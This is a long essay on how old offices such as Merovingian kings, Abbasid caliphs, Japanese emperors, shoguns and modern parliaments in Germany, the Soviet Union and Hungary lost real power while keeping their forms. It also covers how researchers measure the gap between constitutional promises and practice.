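The Merovingians ruled the Franks, in what is now France and western Germany, until 751. The mayor of the palace started as the head of the royal household and came to control the king's estates, access to the king and many appointments. In *The Life of Charlemagne*, Einhard famously describes a king left with his title, long hair and beard, who owned one poor estate and lived on whatever else the mayor allowed him. The king gave ambassadors answers that others had taught him and travelled in an ox cart driven by a ploughman, while the mayor ran everything at home and abroad.

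Einhard had reasons to describe the kings this way. Charlemagne's father, Pippin, was the mayor who replaced the last of them, Childeric III. Einhard admits in his preface that Charlemagne had cared for him since childhood and that he felt deeply indebted to him. World History Commons, a teaching site, classes the book as court history, heavily biased but valuable. Einhard also wrongly states that Pope Stephen approved Childeric's removal, when it was Stephen's predecessor, Zachary.

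Einhard was also writing more than sixty years after Childeric's fall. He skips Charlemagne's childhood because nobody alive could tell him about it. Childeric reigned during those same years, so Einhard probably had no good witness for the king's household either. Some historians think the ox cart was a traditional ceremonial vehicle that Einhard made look ridiculous.

The surviving charters are the best evidence against him. Fewer than forty originals remain, many of them from the archive of Saint-Denis, an abbey near Paris. They include judgments that kings gave in court, surrounded by bishops and nobles. In 697 the court of Childebert III ruled against Drogo, a son of the mayor Pippin II, in a dispute with a monastery over an estate. In 710 it ruled for Saint-Denis in a dispute over the tolls from the abbey's fair, against another of Pippin's sons, Grimoald, who was then the king's own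 mayor.

The family's two lost lawsuits are hard to reconcile with a king who only repeated what his mayor told him. They do not prove that the king was in charge, since a family that powerful could afford to give up some tolls and may have preferred to keep the abbey friendly. Chilperic II, who became king in 715, also granted charters freely and went to war against Charles Martel, the mayor who was Charlemagne's grandfather. Einhard claims that the dynasty had lost its strength long before its end. His description may well fit Childeric in the 740s, but it is probably wrong for the kings of a generation or two earlier.

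Control of appointments and estates seems to have passed first from the Frankish kings to the mayor of the palace, who ran the royal household. Command of the army followed, though the evidence is too thin to be sure of the order. After Pippin II defeated the western Franks at Tertry in 687, his family dominated the mayor's office in every part of the kingdom. Judgments moved later, and by about 750 his grandson Pippin, still only mayor, was deciding Saint-Denis's cases in his own name. Most of the last royal charters that survive went to religious houses in the north. People elsewhere might have stopped thinking a king's grant was worth the journey, or northern archives might have survived better.

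When Theuderic IV died in 737, Charles Martel did not replace him, and scribes dated documents by the years since the king's death. Charles's sons Carloman and Pippin faced revolts after he died, and in 743 they put Childeric on the throne, so a king must still have been useful. In one of his charters, Childeric addresses the mayor Carloman as the man who had put him there. Pippin later sent envoys to ask Pope Zachary whether it was right that Frankish kings had no royal power. According to annals written for Pippin's family, Zachary replied that it was better to call the man with the power king. Pippin took the title in 751.

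### The Abbasid caliphs

The Abbasid caliphs claimed to lead all Muslims as heirs of the Prophet Muhammad, and at their height they ruled from North Africa to Central Asia. They lost control of their soldiers first and their revenue second, with a long recovery in between. Turkish troops recruited by earlier caliphs killed or overthrew four caliphs between 861 and 870. Two capable caliphs then rebuilt the state between 892 and 908, commanding armies in person and retaking Egypt in 905. In 908 court officials chose a boy of 13, al-Muqtadir, to succeed them. Under him spending exceeded revenue, unpaid soldiers rebelled, and in 932 he died in battle against his leading general.

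Four years later the caliph al-Radi could not pay his troops. He gave a provincial governor, Ibn Ra'iq, command of the army, control of taxation, and the title *amir al-umara*, or commander of commanders. Viziers, who had run the civil administration, kept their title but lost most of their duties.

A Muslim ruler traditionally showed his sovereignty by having his name put on coins and spoken in the Friday sermon. Both practices are unusually easy to trace, since coins carry dates and mints, and anyone at the mosque could hear whose name the preacher used. Ahmad ibn Tulun, who governed Egypt and kept much of its revenue, added his name below the caliph's on its coins around 880. In 936 the caliph al-Radi let preachers in Baghdad name the commander Ibn Ra'iq, and by the early 940s the commanders' names were on the capital's coins as well.

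The Buyids, a family of soldiers from the mountains south of the Caspian Sea, took Baghdad at the end of 945. Within weeks they had deposed and blinded the caliph and enthroned another, al-Muti'. As Shia, they had no religious reason to obey a Sunni caliph, but many of their subjects and neighbours did, so they kept him in office on an allowance, at first 2,000 silver dirhams a day. He went on granting titles and robes of honour to rulers who had already won their lands by force.

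In 971–72 a Buyid ruler demanded money from the caliph al-Muti' for a holy war against the Byzantines. According to Miskawayh, a historian who had worked for the Buyids, al-Muti' answered that such a war would be his duty if he had the troops and taxes. He said he had only his name in the sermon, and they could take that too if they liked. He eventually paid, after selling some of his belongings. But the office still had some power. In 1003–04 a later caliph, al-Qadir, successfully refused the Buyid ruler's choice of chief judge.

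### The Japanese court and the shoguns

In Japan the same thing happened several times. From the late eleventh century, emperors were often children, and a retired emperor governed for them from Kyoto. In the 1180s Minamoto no Yoritomo won a civil war and built a warrior government in Kamakura, in the east. In 1185 the court let him appoint stewards to private estates, where they kept order, collected dues and took a share. The court made him shogun, its supreme military commander, in 1192.

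The court therefore lost control of appointments early, along with local revenue and policing. The number of estates the grant covered is uncertain because the main account, the *Azuma Kagami*, is a chronicle that Kamakura officials compiled roughly a century later. The court still kept its own law courts and a large income for generations.

Yoritomo's heirs soon lost control to the Hōjō, his widow's family. In 1203 her father, Hōjō Tokimasa, replaced the second shogun with an 11-year-old brother, Sanetomo, and became regent. He began confirming warriors' land rights in documents that he alone signed, though they closed with a formula attributing the order to the shogun. The Hōjō were issuing these documents before they controlled the board that supervised the shogun's warriors. Tokimasa's son Yoshitoki took over that board only in 1213, after destroying the rival family that had run it.

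The change was uneven. From 1209, once Sanetomo had grown up, his own chancellery issued documents, and historians now think he was more active than they once believed. After his nephew murdered him in 1219, the Hōjō sent to Kyoto for an infant to succeed him, and Yoshitoki signed documents alone. The six shoguns who followed Sanetomo all took office as children, aged about two to thirteen, and the Hōjō sent several of them back to Kyoto once they were grown.

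In 1221 the retired emperor Go-Toba ordered warriors to attack Yoshitoki. In his edict he complained that the shogun was a small child and that Yoshitoki was making decisions for the whole country in the child's name. The edict is an unusually clear official statement of a paper-practice gap, the distance between written rules and what people do. Go-Toba lost within a month. According to the *Azuma Kagami*, he blamed his advisers and promised to issue decrees as Kamakura requested. The Hōjō exiled three retired emperors, confiscated about 3,000 estates and placed two of their own men in Kyoto to watch the court.

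Eventually the regency lost its power too. Hōjō Tokiyori resigned as regent in 1256 but kept ruling as head of the family, and his successors as family head increasingly made decisions in private meetings at home. Regents continued to sign the documents, so an observer could no longer identify who held power by checking the signature, a method that had worked in 1203.

### Which traces came early

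In Rome and Baghdad, control of the soldiers shifted first. In Francia and under the shoguns, control of a household and its paperwork seems to have shifted first, and military command later. An observer who watched only the army would have noticed the change late in the latter two cases. The Roman and Abbasid cases also suggest that whoever pays the soldiers tends to end up commanding them, which is a reason to watch the budget as well as the chain of command.

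How soon a shift in power leaves a visible trace depends partly on whether the new ruler wants people to see it. Augustus came to power after Romans had murdered Julius Caesar for looking too much like a king, so he had good reason to keep the assemblies voting. A commander in Baghdad had rivals to impress and wanted his name in the sermon, so coins and prayers changed quickly there, while Roman laws and elections changed slowly. Someone choosing an indicator should ask who controls it and what that person gains from leaving it unchanged.

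Several of the best signs came from people with something to lose, such as mutineers who wanted better pay or a governor in need of a defence. Nobody had designed these signs as measures, and a ruler managing appearances could easily overlook them.

| Case | Form kept | Resource that moved first | Earliest countable trace | Open recognition | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | Consuls, senate, assemblies | Soldiers | 27 BC: most legions under Augustus's appointees | AD 69–70: law for Vespasian | About 95 |
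| Merovingians | King | Appointments and estates, probably | 687: one family dominates the mayor's office | 751: Pippin becomes king | 64 |
| Abbasids | Caliph | Soldiers | About 880: governor's name on Egyptian coins | 936: Ibn Ra'iq's appointment | About 56 |
| Japanese court | Emperor and retired emperor | Appointments | 1185: stewards on estates | 1221: Go-Toba's promise to decree as asked | 36 |
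| Kamakura shoguns | Shogun | Paperwork and appointments | 1203: regent signs alone | 1221: Go-Toba's edict | 18 |

The delays in the last column depend heavily on which dates are chosen, so an average of them would be meaningless. For the Abbasids, counting from the death of al-Muqtadir in 932, after their recovery, cuts the delay from about 56 years to four. For the shoguns, counting from 1219 cuts it from 18 years to two. For Rome, one could argue that recognition came in AD 14, when the senators begged Tiberius to rule, which would cut the delay from 95 years to 40.

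### How far four cases can go

All the cases here were chosen because the old office lost its power, so they can't show how often the same signs appear and nothing follows. There were certainly false alarms. Al-Fadl ibn Sahl, chief minister to the caliph al-Ma'mun, held both civil and military command, and his title was on the coins. Assassins killed him in 818, and al-Ma'mun governed for himself for another fifteen years. Sejanus, the commander of Tiberius's guard, seemed to be running Rome while the emperor lived on Capri, until Tiberius had him arrested and executed in AD 31. Louis XIV of France became king at the age of four, so treating child rulers as a warning sign would have produced a false alarm in his case.

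When losses of power are rare, most warnings can be false alarms. Suppose 5% of royal courts lose their power within a generation, and a sign appears beforehand in all of them but also in 20% of the courts that keep their power. Out of 1,000 courts, 50 would show the sign and lose power, while 190 would show it and keep power. A court with the sign would therefore have only about a 21% chance of losing its power. These figures are invented, and the real ones can't be estimated from four cases chosen for their outcome.

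These four cases would only weakly support even the claim that a sign always comes before a loss. If four losses drawn at random all showed the sign, the true share of losses with the sign could still be as low as 47%, which would produce that result about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). These four were not drawn at random. They are famous and well documented, and each loss eventually became public. Historians are less likely to list an office that lost its power without anyone ever admitting it, so the real delays may be longer than those in the table.

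The cases show that a loss of power can reverse for a time, and that offices don't always lose the same resource first. All of them are monarchies or would-be monarchies in farming societies, where a few thousand armed men could decide who ruled.

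## What changed in modern states that kept their parliaments and elections?

Modern parliaments number their laws and publish minutes, so researchers studying their decline can count things that nobody recorded in tenth-century Baghdad. The records of three parliaments are unusually full. The German Reichstag lost its power to Hitler's government in 1933 but went on meeting until 1942. The 1936 Soviet constitution made the Supreme Soviet the country's only lawmaker, but it had hardly any power to lose. In Hungary, a party that won two-thirds of the seats in 2010 turned parliament into a tool of the government, and voters removed the party from power in April 2026.

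### The Reichstag

The Enabling Act of 23 March 1933 let the German government make laws without parliament, even laws that contradicted the constitution. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Enabling Act*, the Nazis kept all 81 Communists and 26 of the 120 Social Democrats from taking their seats. The other 94 Social Democrats voted against the bill, and every other party present voted for it.

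The Reichstag formally gave up very little. *The Enabling Act (March 24, 1933)*, in German History in Documents and Images, allows the cabinet to enact laws "as well as" parliament, which kept its own right to legislate. The Act also barred the government from making laws about the existence of the Reichstag. Hitler told its members that he would use his new power only in emergencies.

The Reichstag met only 19 more times and passed seven laws, while the government enacted 986, according to the Bundestag's *National Socialism (1933–1945)*. From November 1933, voters could only accept or reject a single list of candidates. The Reichstag appointed committees that December, but they never met, and it appointed none after the 1936 election. A seat still brought prestige and a good income. At the last sitting, in April 1942, members stood to approve a resolution that Hitler was not bound by existing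 law.

These figures came too late to serve as a warning, because Hitler's opponents were already in camps. The figures from the three years before are more useful. As the Depression deepened, President Hindenburg's chancellors governed more and more by emergency decree. By the usual count, the Reichstag passed 98 laws in 1930, 34 in 1931 and 5 in 1932, while the number of decrees rose from 5 to 44 and then to 66. Decrees therefore went from 5% of the combined total to 56% and then to 93%. The Reichstag sat for 94 days in 1930, about 40 in 1931 and 13 in 1932.

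The government ruled by decree openly. The Reichstag had no stable majority, and the Social Democrats tolerated the decrees because they feared another election would help the Nazis. Members could still reject a government, although they could not agree on a replacement. In September 1932 they voted 512 to 42 against the chancellor, Franz von Papen, but he already had an order from Hindenburg dissolving the Reichstag.

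The decree share had also given a false alarm during the hyperinflation of 1923, when German governments ruled by decree and under two temporary enabling acts. Both acts lapsed within months, and the Reichstag went back to making laws. A German who remembered this had some reason to stay calm in 1931. The Act of 1933 was also due to expire after four years, but German History in Documents and Images' *Extension of the "Enabling Act"* records that the Reichstag extended it in 1937 and 1939, and Hitler made it permanent by decree in 1943. The failure of emergency powers to lapse on time may be a better warning sign than their use.

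### The Supreme Soviet

The 1936 constitution gave the Supreme Soviet the sole right to make laws for the Soviet Union and required it to meet twice a year. It met for a few days at a time and approved what the Communist Party's leaders had already decided. Between sessions its standing committee, the Presidium, issued edicts for the full body to confirm later. In June 1940 one of these edicts made it a crime to leave a job without permission, and the deputies confirmed it that August. The Supreme Soviet did not meet at all in 1943, and the election due in 1941 did not take place until 1946.

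In the first election to the Supreme Soviet of the Soviet Union, in December 1937, the official candidates received 98.6% of the vote on a turnout of 96.8%. Each ballot paper carried an instruction to cross out every name but one, although it listed only one candidate. For about the next fifty years, the deputies elected to the Supreme Soviet voted unanimously.

All these figures were extreme from the start and stayed that way, so they could not serve as a warning of change. The change had happened earlier, in the bodies that came before the Supreme Soviet. The Congress of Soviets, which earlier constitutions had made the highest authority, met four times in 1918 and once a year from 1919 to 1922, but by the 1930s four years passed between meetings. The Communist Party held the real authority, and its congress met every year until 1925, then only in 1927, 1930, 1934, 1939 and 1952.

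The gaps between party congresses were public, and an observer could have seen from them that power was passing from the party to Stalin. In 1956 his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, revealed that 98 of the 139 full and candidate members whom the 1934 congress had elected to the party's Central Committee had been arrested and shot. At the time, many foreigners were looking at the constitution instead of the congresses. The British social reformers Sidney and Beatrice Webb published *Soviet Communism: A New Civilisation?* in 1935 and dropped the question mark from the 1937 edition, at the height of the terror.

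### Hungary after 2010

Hungary is the best place to look for early signs because its parliament had real power beforehand and the decline took years. In April 2010, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its small Christian Democratic ally won two-thirds of the seats, enough to change the constitution without other parties' votes.

In the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union's *Assessing the First Wave of Legislation by Hungary's New Parliament*, three Hungarian organisations reviewed the parliament's first three months. They found that individual MPs had introduced 45 of the 56 bills that became law, and the government had introduced 11. Ministries had to publish their drafts and invite comments, but MPs did not have to. Parliament had also amended the constitution six times in ten weeks. One amendment let the governing parties nominate judges to the Constitutional Court without the opposition's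 agreement.

Lawmaking in Hungary also became faster. Kazai, in *The Instrumentalization of Parliamentary Legislation and its Possible Remedies*, found that the average bill took 34 days from introduction to final vote in 2010–14, down from 50 in the two terms before. Czibik and Tóth (2014), in *The Quality of Hungarian Legislation 1998-2012*, measured the time up to publication as 41 days in 2010–12, compared with 56 to 84 under the previous five governments.

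A shorter time could mean that parliament had become more efficient, so Czibik and Tóth also checked how often it had to correct its own work. It amended 26% of the laws of 2011 within a year, compared with 4% to 10% of those from mid-2006 to 2009. Kazai puts the figure for 2011 at a third and adds that parliament passed 18 laws in December 2011 that it amended before the month ended.

The table combines Kazai's figures with parliamentary statistics collected by the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025), a human rights organisation. A dash means neither source gives a figure.

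| Term | 1998–2002 | 2002–06 | 2006–10 | 2010–14 | 2014–18 | 2018–22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws passed | 460 | 573 | 589 | 859 | 730 | 597 |
| Average days to final vote | 76 | 50 | 50 | 34 | – | – |
| Laws passed in under ten days | 6 | 35 | 37 | 104 | – | – |
| Bills from governing-party MPs | – | – | 127 | 356 | 169 | 54 |
| Uses of the urgent procedure | 48 | 164 | 152 | 134 | 7 | 10 |

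A warning based only on how fast parliament passed laws would have come two terms too early. When a left-wing coalition took over from Orbán's first government in 2002, the average time to pass a law fell by 26 days, a bigger drop than in 2010, and use of the urgent procedure more than tripled. Those parties lost the 2010 election and left office in the normal way. In 2010, faster lawmaking was accompanied by a large number of MPs' bills and new rules on who chose the judges.

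After 2014 several of these signs improved, although Hungary's parliament had not recovered. Parliament hardly used the urgent procedure any more, because new rules limited its use. Bills from governing-party MPs fell to 54, fewer than half as many as under the previous government. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee reports that ministries had practically stopped consulting the public by then, so the government presumably had less need to have MPs submit its bills. The average bill still took about 37 days, according to *The Hungarian governments in the decade of crises (2015–2024)* (2025). Someone who started watching in 2018 could easily have concluded that parliament was recovering.

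The few fast bills that remained were important, which a simple count of fast-track bills would not show. In February 2023, after the Hungarian Medical Chamber protested against health reforms, parliament received a bill that took away much of the chamber's power and passed it the next day. In March 2025, parliament took little more than 24 hours to pass a law aimed at banning Budapest Pride.

Public consultation also improved on paper. To get European Union money, Hungary's government accepted a rule in 2022 that ministries must consult the public on 90% of their drafts, and official reports show that it met the target. According to data cited by the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, ministries published 1,730 drafts over the next two years, kept only six open for comment for longer than the legal minimum of eight days, and rejected at least 88% of the comments. One bill reached parliament ten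 minutes after it was published for consultation.

Some of the most obvious measures changed little or late. *The Hungarian governments in the decade of crises* finds that parliament had only 16% fewer sitting days in the emergency years than before them. Government decrees peaked at 832 in 2021, during the pandemic, but had already approached or passed 500 in several earlier years. Hours of debate per law fell sooner. Daily News Hungary's *Parliament approves 255 laws in 2013* (2013) reports that parliament passed 30 more laws than in 2012 while its sittings shrank from 918 hours to 795, which works out to 3.1 hours per law, down from 4.1.

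The opposition's record is harder to interpret. Only 3 of its 533 bills passed in 2010–14, but earlier oppositions' share of bills passed had never exceeded about 4%. Governments dominate lawmaking in most parliamentary systems.

Parliament then turned to personnel. In 2011 it enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15, which gave the governing parties more seats to fill. At the start of 2012 it removed András Baka, the head of the Supreme Court and a critic of its judicial reforms, three years before his term ended. It also lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, forcing out more than 200, and ended the data protection commissioner's term early.

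The MPs' bills and the new nomination rule came within weeks of the new parliament's first sitting. The faster lawmaking and hasty corrections showed up in the figures over the next two years, and by the start of 2012 anyone could count the early removals. The surge in decrees came much later. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's panel of constitutional lawyers, warned in 2013 that the majority was treating the constitution as a political tool. The European Parliament declared in September 2018 that Hungary was at clear risk of seriously breaching EU values, and the best-known democracy ratings dropped around the same time. If 2018 counts as the date of broad outside agreement, the earliest signs appeared eight years before it, and the three Hungarian organisations had published them in the first summer.

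### How legal steps add up

Hungary is a standard example of democratic backsliding, the gradual weakening of democratic institutions, usually by an elected government using legal means. Rogers (2025), in *Time, Space and Information*, stresses that such governments stay within the letter of the law while using it to escape checks and competition. Kazai similarly concludes that the government formally broke no law with the MPs' bills but abused the procedure.

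Each step in Hungary had a respectable purpose or a precedent. MPs in most democracies can introduce bills, and parliamentary committees often reflect each party's share of seats. Hungary's rule that the most important laws need a two-thirds majority was meant to protect the opposition. But a party with two-thirds of the seats could pass those laws alone, and a later government with a smaller majority could not repeal them. Once it controlled judicial nominations, the party with two-thirds could also choose the judges who would review its laws. The Constitutional Court declined to examine how the government prepared its bills, so the government could keep bypassing the usual procedure by having MPs introduce them.

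The early steps look harmless because removing one check adds little risk while several others remain. Suppose five bodies can each stop an abusive law, and each does so half the time, independently of the others. Such a law gets past all five about 3% of the time. With four bodies left, the figure is about 6%, with three it is 12.5%, with two 25%, with one 50%, and with none 100%. Each removal doubles the risk, but the first adds about 3 percentage points and the last adds 50, so anyone who objects to the first will seem to be overreacting.

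The numbers are invented, and the assumption of independence is probably too generous, because a government that controls one body can use it to weaken the next. But an observer who judges each reform on its own merits will still go wrong. It is better to ask how many bodies can still say no to the government and when each last did so.

### The 2026 election and after

On 12 April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats in Hungary's parliament, according to n-tv's *Ungarns Regierungspartei ändert Verfassung fundamental* (2026). Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, notes that 54% of the vote gave Tisza about 70% of the seats, very close to what the same share had given Fidesz in 2022. The electoral system favoured whichever party came first, and this time that was Orbán's opponent. Hungary's parliament had stopped checking the government, but voters could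 still replace the government in an election, which voters in Germany after 1933 and in the Soviet Union could not do.

The new government then did several things that had been warning signs in 2010. On 13 July, parliament amended the constitution by 139 votes to 6 while Fidesz boycotted the vote, according to New Vision's *Hungary approves constitutional amendment allowing president's removal* (2026). The amendment ended President Tamás Sulyok's term and set a retirement age of 70 for Constitutional Court judges. Sulyok, whom Fidesz had put in office, signed it on 18 July, and his term would end the day after it took effect, according to Euronews' *Hungarian president signs constitutional amendment ending own mandate* (2026). The Irish Times' *Hungary's president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment* (2026) reports that he said he had no choice but to rubber-stamp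 it.

Later that month parliament rushed through the election of Tisza's candidate to the Constitutional Court. HRT's *Magyarova Tisza u "žurbi" imenovala novog suca ustavnog suda* (2026) reports that critics compared the process to Orbán's methods. In August parliament elected András Baka president by 140 votes to 6, with Fidesz again boycotting. Orbán's majority had removed Baka from the Supreme Court, according to ABC News' *Hungary's Parliament taps András Baka as president as part of Orbán-era purge* (2026).

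Counts of early removals, constitutional amendments and lopsided votes can't show whether a government is capturing a state or repairing it. Magyar's supporters can fairly argue that nobody can restore independent courts while leaving every loyalist in place. His government has also limited prime ministers, including Magyar himself, to eight years in office. But Rogers warns that new governments have reasons to keep the extra powers they inherit, and cites research showing that nearly 90% of democracies that turned around after 1994 had not regained their earlier level of democracy within five years.

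The next few years should provide better evidence, such as whether the Constitutional Court, with its new judges, rules against the government on something important, and whether ministries give the public more than eight days to comment on a long bill. People can also count both of these, and a government determined to capture institutions would find them hard to fake.

### Dormant bodies that came back

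If an institution has lost its substance, it is tempting to conclude that its form is worthless. Several rulers have made this mistake.

The Tokugawa shoguns had governed Japan for more than 250 years in the name of emperors with no army and little money. In 1858, under American pressure to sign a trade treaty, the shogun's government asked Emperor Kōmei to approve it, expecting a formality, but he refused. The government signed anyway, and its enemies rallied around his refusal. In 1863 the shogun travelled to Kyoto to see the emperor, which no shogun had done since 1634. In January 1868 soldiers from the domain of Satsuma and its allies seized the palace gates, and the court proclaimed that Kōmei's 15-year-old son, Meiji, was resuming power. Satsuma and its allies then won a civil war against the shogun's supporters. The emperor's office became more powerful, but most of the real authority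 went to the men who had organised the shogun's overthrow.

In Italy, the Grand Council of Fascism, the governing party's highest body, had not met for more than three and a half years when Mussolini called it together on 24 July 1943. The Allies had landed in Sicily and bombed Rome. After a debate that lasted into the night, 19 members voted for a motion asking King Victor Emmanuel III to take back command of the armed forces. The motion was not binding, but the constitution of 1848 was still in force and allowed the king to dismiss his ministers. The king dismissed Mussolini the next afternoon and had the military police arrest him. The new government abolished the Grand Council within days.

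The most surprising revivals took place in the Soviet Union, where each republic's legislature had been as docile as the central one. In November 1988 Estonia's legislature declared that its laws took precedence over Soviet laws, although its members had been elected unopposed. Competitive elections followed in 1990, and that March Lithuania's new legislature declared independence by 124 votes to none, with six abstentions. Anyone who treated unanimous votes as a sign of a powerless legislature would have wrongly grouped this vote with those of 1938. Soviet constitutions had promised the republics a right to secede since 1924, when nobody expected them to use it. The central government tried an economic blockade of Lithuania and then sent in troops, who killed 14 people in Vilnius in January 1991. After a failed coup in Moscow that August, the central government was too weak to stop any republic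 from leaving.

All these revivals needed a rule that was still on the books, people willing to use it, and armed force that the ruler did not control or could not bring himself to use. Two earlier attempts had the rule and the people but not the force. After the murder of the emperor Caligula in AD 41, Roman senators debated restoring the Republic, but the imperial guard had already chosen his uncle Claudius. Go-Toba's edict against the Hōjō regents failed for the same reason in 1221. Most failures are probably less well recorded, so we can't estimate from the successes how often a dormant body recovers.

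The rules are the easiest to track, since anyone can keep a list of powers that haven't been repealed. But the list is almost no help in predicting when a power will be used, because a clause can go unused for 60 years before it matters. The list is most informative when it gets shorter, because a ruler who repeals an unused power may think somebody could use it.

Budgets, chains of command and oaths can also show who controls the armed forces. Italian soldiers swore loyalty to the king throughout Mussolini's rule, so they had a lawful reason to obey when the king dismissed him. German soldiers had to swear loyalty to Hitler personally from August 1934, and the Reichstag never had troops it could call on. An observer comparing the two dictatorships in 1935 could have learned more from the soldiers' oaths than from the record of either parliament.

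Willingness to act is the hardest to measure, because people have good reason to hide it. Mussolini's remaining followers, for example, shot five of the men who had voted against him. Willingness sometimes shows beforehand in small ways. Somebody important may start asking a powerless office for approval, as the shogun's government did in 1858, or a few members may stop voting yes. In October 1988, after half a century of unanimity, some deputies in the Supreme Soviet voted against decrees on demonstrations and police powers. The decrees passed easily, and Estonia's declaration came less than a month later.

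## How can the gap between written rules and practice be measured?

Researchers usually measure the gap between rules and practice by listing what the rules promise, finding out what people actually do, and comparing the two. Political scientists and lawyers have done this for most of the world's constitutions, and economists have done it in more detail for central banks and courts. They mainly wanted to compare countries, and few designed their measures to give early warning. How well the measures would do that depends on how soon the data are available and whether a government can improve its score without behaving better.

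### Sham constitutions

In *Sham Constitutions* (2013), the legal scholars David Law and Mila Versteeg scored governments on how far they kept their constitutional promises. Law and Versteeg read 729 constitutions that 188 countries adopted between 1946 and 2010, and recorded which of 15 rights each one promised (Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt, *The Comparative Constitutional Compliance Database*, 2023). The rights cover protections of the person, such as the ban on torture; civil and political freedoms, such as the right to vote; and social and group rights, such as education and the protection of minorities. To measure practice, Law and Versteeg relied mainly on the CIRI dataset, which rates governments' respect for human rights from 1981 onwards.

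A country's score is the average of its practice ratings on the rights it has promised:

$$S = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of rights the constitution promises, and each $p$ is a rating from 0 to 1 of how well the government respects one of them. The score ranges from 0, if the government breaks every promise, to 1, if it keeps them all. Rights outside the constitution don't count. If a constitution promises ten rights and the government fully respects five and ignores five, the score is 0.5.

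*Uganda at 50 and the problem of "sham constitutions"* (Law, 2012) ranks Sudan's constitution as the worst sham, followed closely by Zimbabwe's. Uganda's was not among the worst 25, although one of the country's constitutional lawyers had just called it an illusory law. Russia's ranked fifth from the bottom, and Slovenia's was the third-strongest in the world. Of 26 post-socialist countries, 18 had strong constitutions and six had sham ones. Russia, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan scored zero on civil and political freedoms.

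Law adds that countries that promise little do not fare too badly, whatever they do in practice. The formula alone would not produce that result, since a country that promised one right and broke it would score zero. The list of worst shams presumably also reflects how much each country promised.

Some of Law and Versteeg's practice ratings were crude. For the rights to health and education, they used life expectancy and literacy, and had to decide what level of each counted as keeping the promise. Their score also gives every right the same weight. In *Which Constitutional Provisions Are Most Important?*, Albert, Barak-Corren and colleagues (2024) point out that constitutions cover everything from presidential term limits to the flag, and that researchers have rarely studied which provisions matter most. This is a serious gap for early warning, because a ruler who breaks one promise about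 elections may not need to break any others for years.

### When the promise shrinks

A government can close the gap by keeping more of its promises or by making fewer. If the government in the example deletes four of the five rights it ignores, its score rises from 0.5 to 0.83 (five out of six), even though it treats nobody any better.

China is the best-known case of a gap that seemed to close this way. *Constitutional Text and Political Reality in China* (Albert, 2013) reports that Law and Versteeg ranked China's constitution among the 25 worst shams in 1986. By 2006 it had moved from that list to the 25 weakest constitutions, which promise little and deliver little.

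China probably came to promise less, relative to other countries, because they had started promising more. Its 1982 constitution was in force in both years, and a 2004 amendment added a clause on human rights. Chilton and Versteeg (2025), in *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation*, count how many of 102 possible rights each constitution contains, and find that the median rose from 24 in 1946 to 44 in 2018. A list of rights that looked generous in the 1980s could therefore look short twenty years later, even if its text had not changed.

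China's 1978 constitution included a right to strike, and its 1982 constitution left it out. If the authorities had been ignoring the right anyway, any gap measure that covered strikes would have shown its removal as progress.

Some authoritarian constitutions openly restrict rights. Law and Versteeg (2014), in *Constitutional Variation among Strains of Authoritarianism*, give the example of Saudi Arabia, whose constitution obliges the media to "employ courteous language" and conform to state regulation. They find such candour more often in monarchies and military regimes than in civilian or one-party dictatorships. These constitutions have a small gap between text and practice, but unkept promises may be more useful to citizens, who can demand that the government honour them. In 2013, Chinese intellectuals were urging the Communist Party to enforce its own constitution, which they could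 not have done if the text had openly denied the rights they wanted.

A fairly simple remedy is to hold the list of promises fixed, just as statisticians who measure inflation price the same basket of goods from one year to the next. The government in the example would still score 0.5 after its deletions if it were judged against its original ten rights. But a fixed list counts every repeal as a loss, even the repeal of rules that had stopped making sense, so someone has to review the list now and then.

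Promising more rights may not help either. Chilton and Versteeg studied 96 new constitutions and found that countries whose constitutions were in the top quarter by number of rights later had human rights scores about a third of a standard deviation lower than the rest. They argue that a government with dozens of duties can choose which ones to neglect, and can cite one right to justify violating another. They write that Vladimir Putin's government cited the protection of children and the family when it restricted free speech in Russia. Because they had no natural experiment, they do not claim to have shown that promising more rights caused the lower scores. Gutmann and colleagues examined 14 mostly classic rights and legal guarantees and found no significant link between how many of them a constitution promises and how well the government complies. Both results could be true if the problem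 comes from the many newer, less common rights.

### The compliance database

The database that Gutmann and colleagues built covers 175 countries from 1900 to 2020. It tracks 14 constitutional rules in four areas.

| Area | Rules |
|---|---|
| Property rights and the rule of law | Private property, judicial independence, equality before the law, rule of law |
| Political rights | Freedom of association, freedom of assembly, right to form parties |
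| Civil rights | Free media, free speech, free movement, religious freedom |
| Basic human rights | Right to life, freedom from slavery, protection from torture |

The written side comes from the Comparative Constitutions Project, whose coders have read nearly every national constitution since 1789. The practical side comes from Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, a project that asks thousands of experts to rate their countries' institutions. (Political scientists disagree about how far to trust such ratings.)

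Matching written rules to ratings of practice takes some judgement. A constitution counts as promising free media if it guarantees media freedom or bans censorship. Practice is usually rated on a five-point scale, and a government counts as keeping its promise if it scores in the top two categories. It can therefore count as respecting freedom of assembly even if officials arbitrarily refuse permission to assemble in rare cases. When several ratings apply to one rule, the government has to pass all of them, so a country with an independent supreme court but lower courts that obey the government fails on judicial independence.

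Each rule then gets a 1 if the constitution promises it and the government keeps it, a 0 if the government breaks that promise, and a 0.5 if the constitution doesn't mention it. This coding reduces the reward for deleting promises but does not remove it. If the ten rights in the earlier example were among the 14 rules, a plain average would rise from 0.50 to 0.64 after the deletions, compared with 0.83 under Law and Versteeg's formula. The database weights the rules within each area using a statistical technique called factor analysis, so the real figures would differ somewhat.

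The pass mark can hide early decline. A government that slips from the top category to the second still scores 1 on that rule, and its score drops to 0 only if it then slips to the third. The underlying ratings are more useful for early warning because they show the first slip.

Compliance has risen over the period, mostly around 1990, when the Cold War ended. It correlates strongly with democracy (0.72) and only weakly with income per head (0.26). Military dictatorships comply least. Compliance fell markedly in Hungary and Poland in the decade before 2020. The fall in Hungary gives some confidence in the measure. For most of that decade Orbán's majority was large enough to rewrite the constitution alone, and a measure of the gap between rules and practice might easily have missed a government that changed the rules to suit itself.

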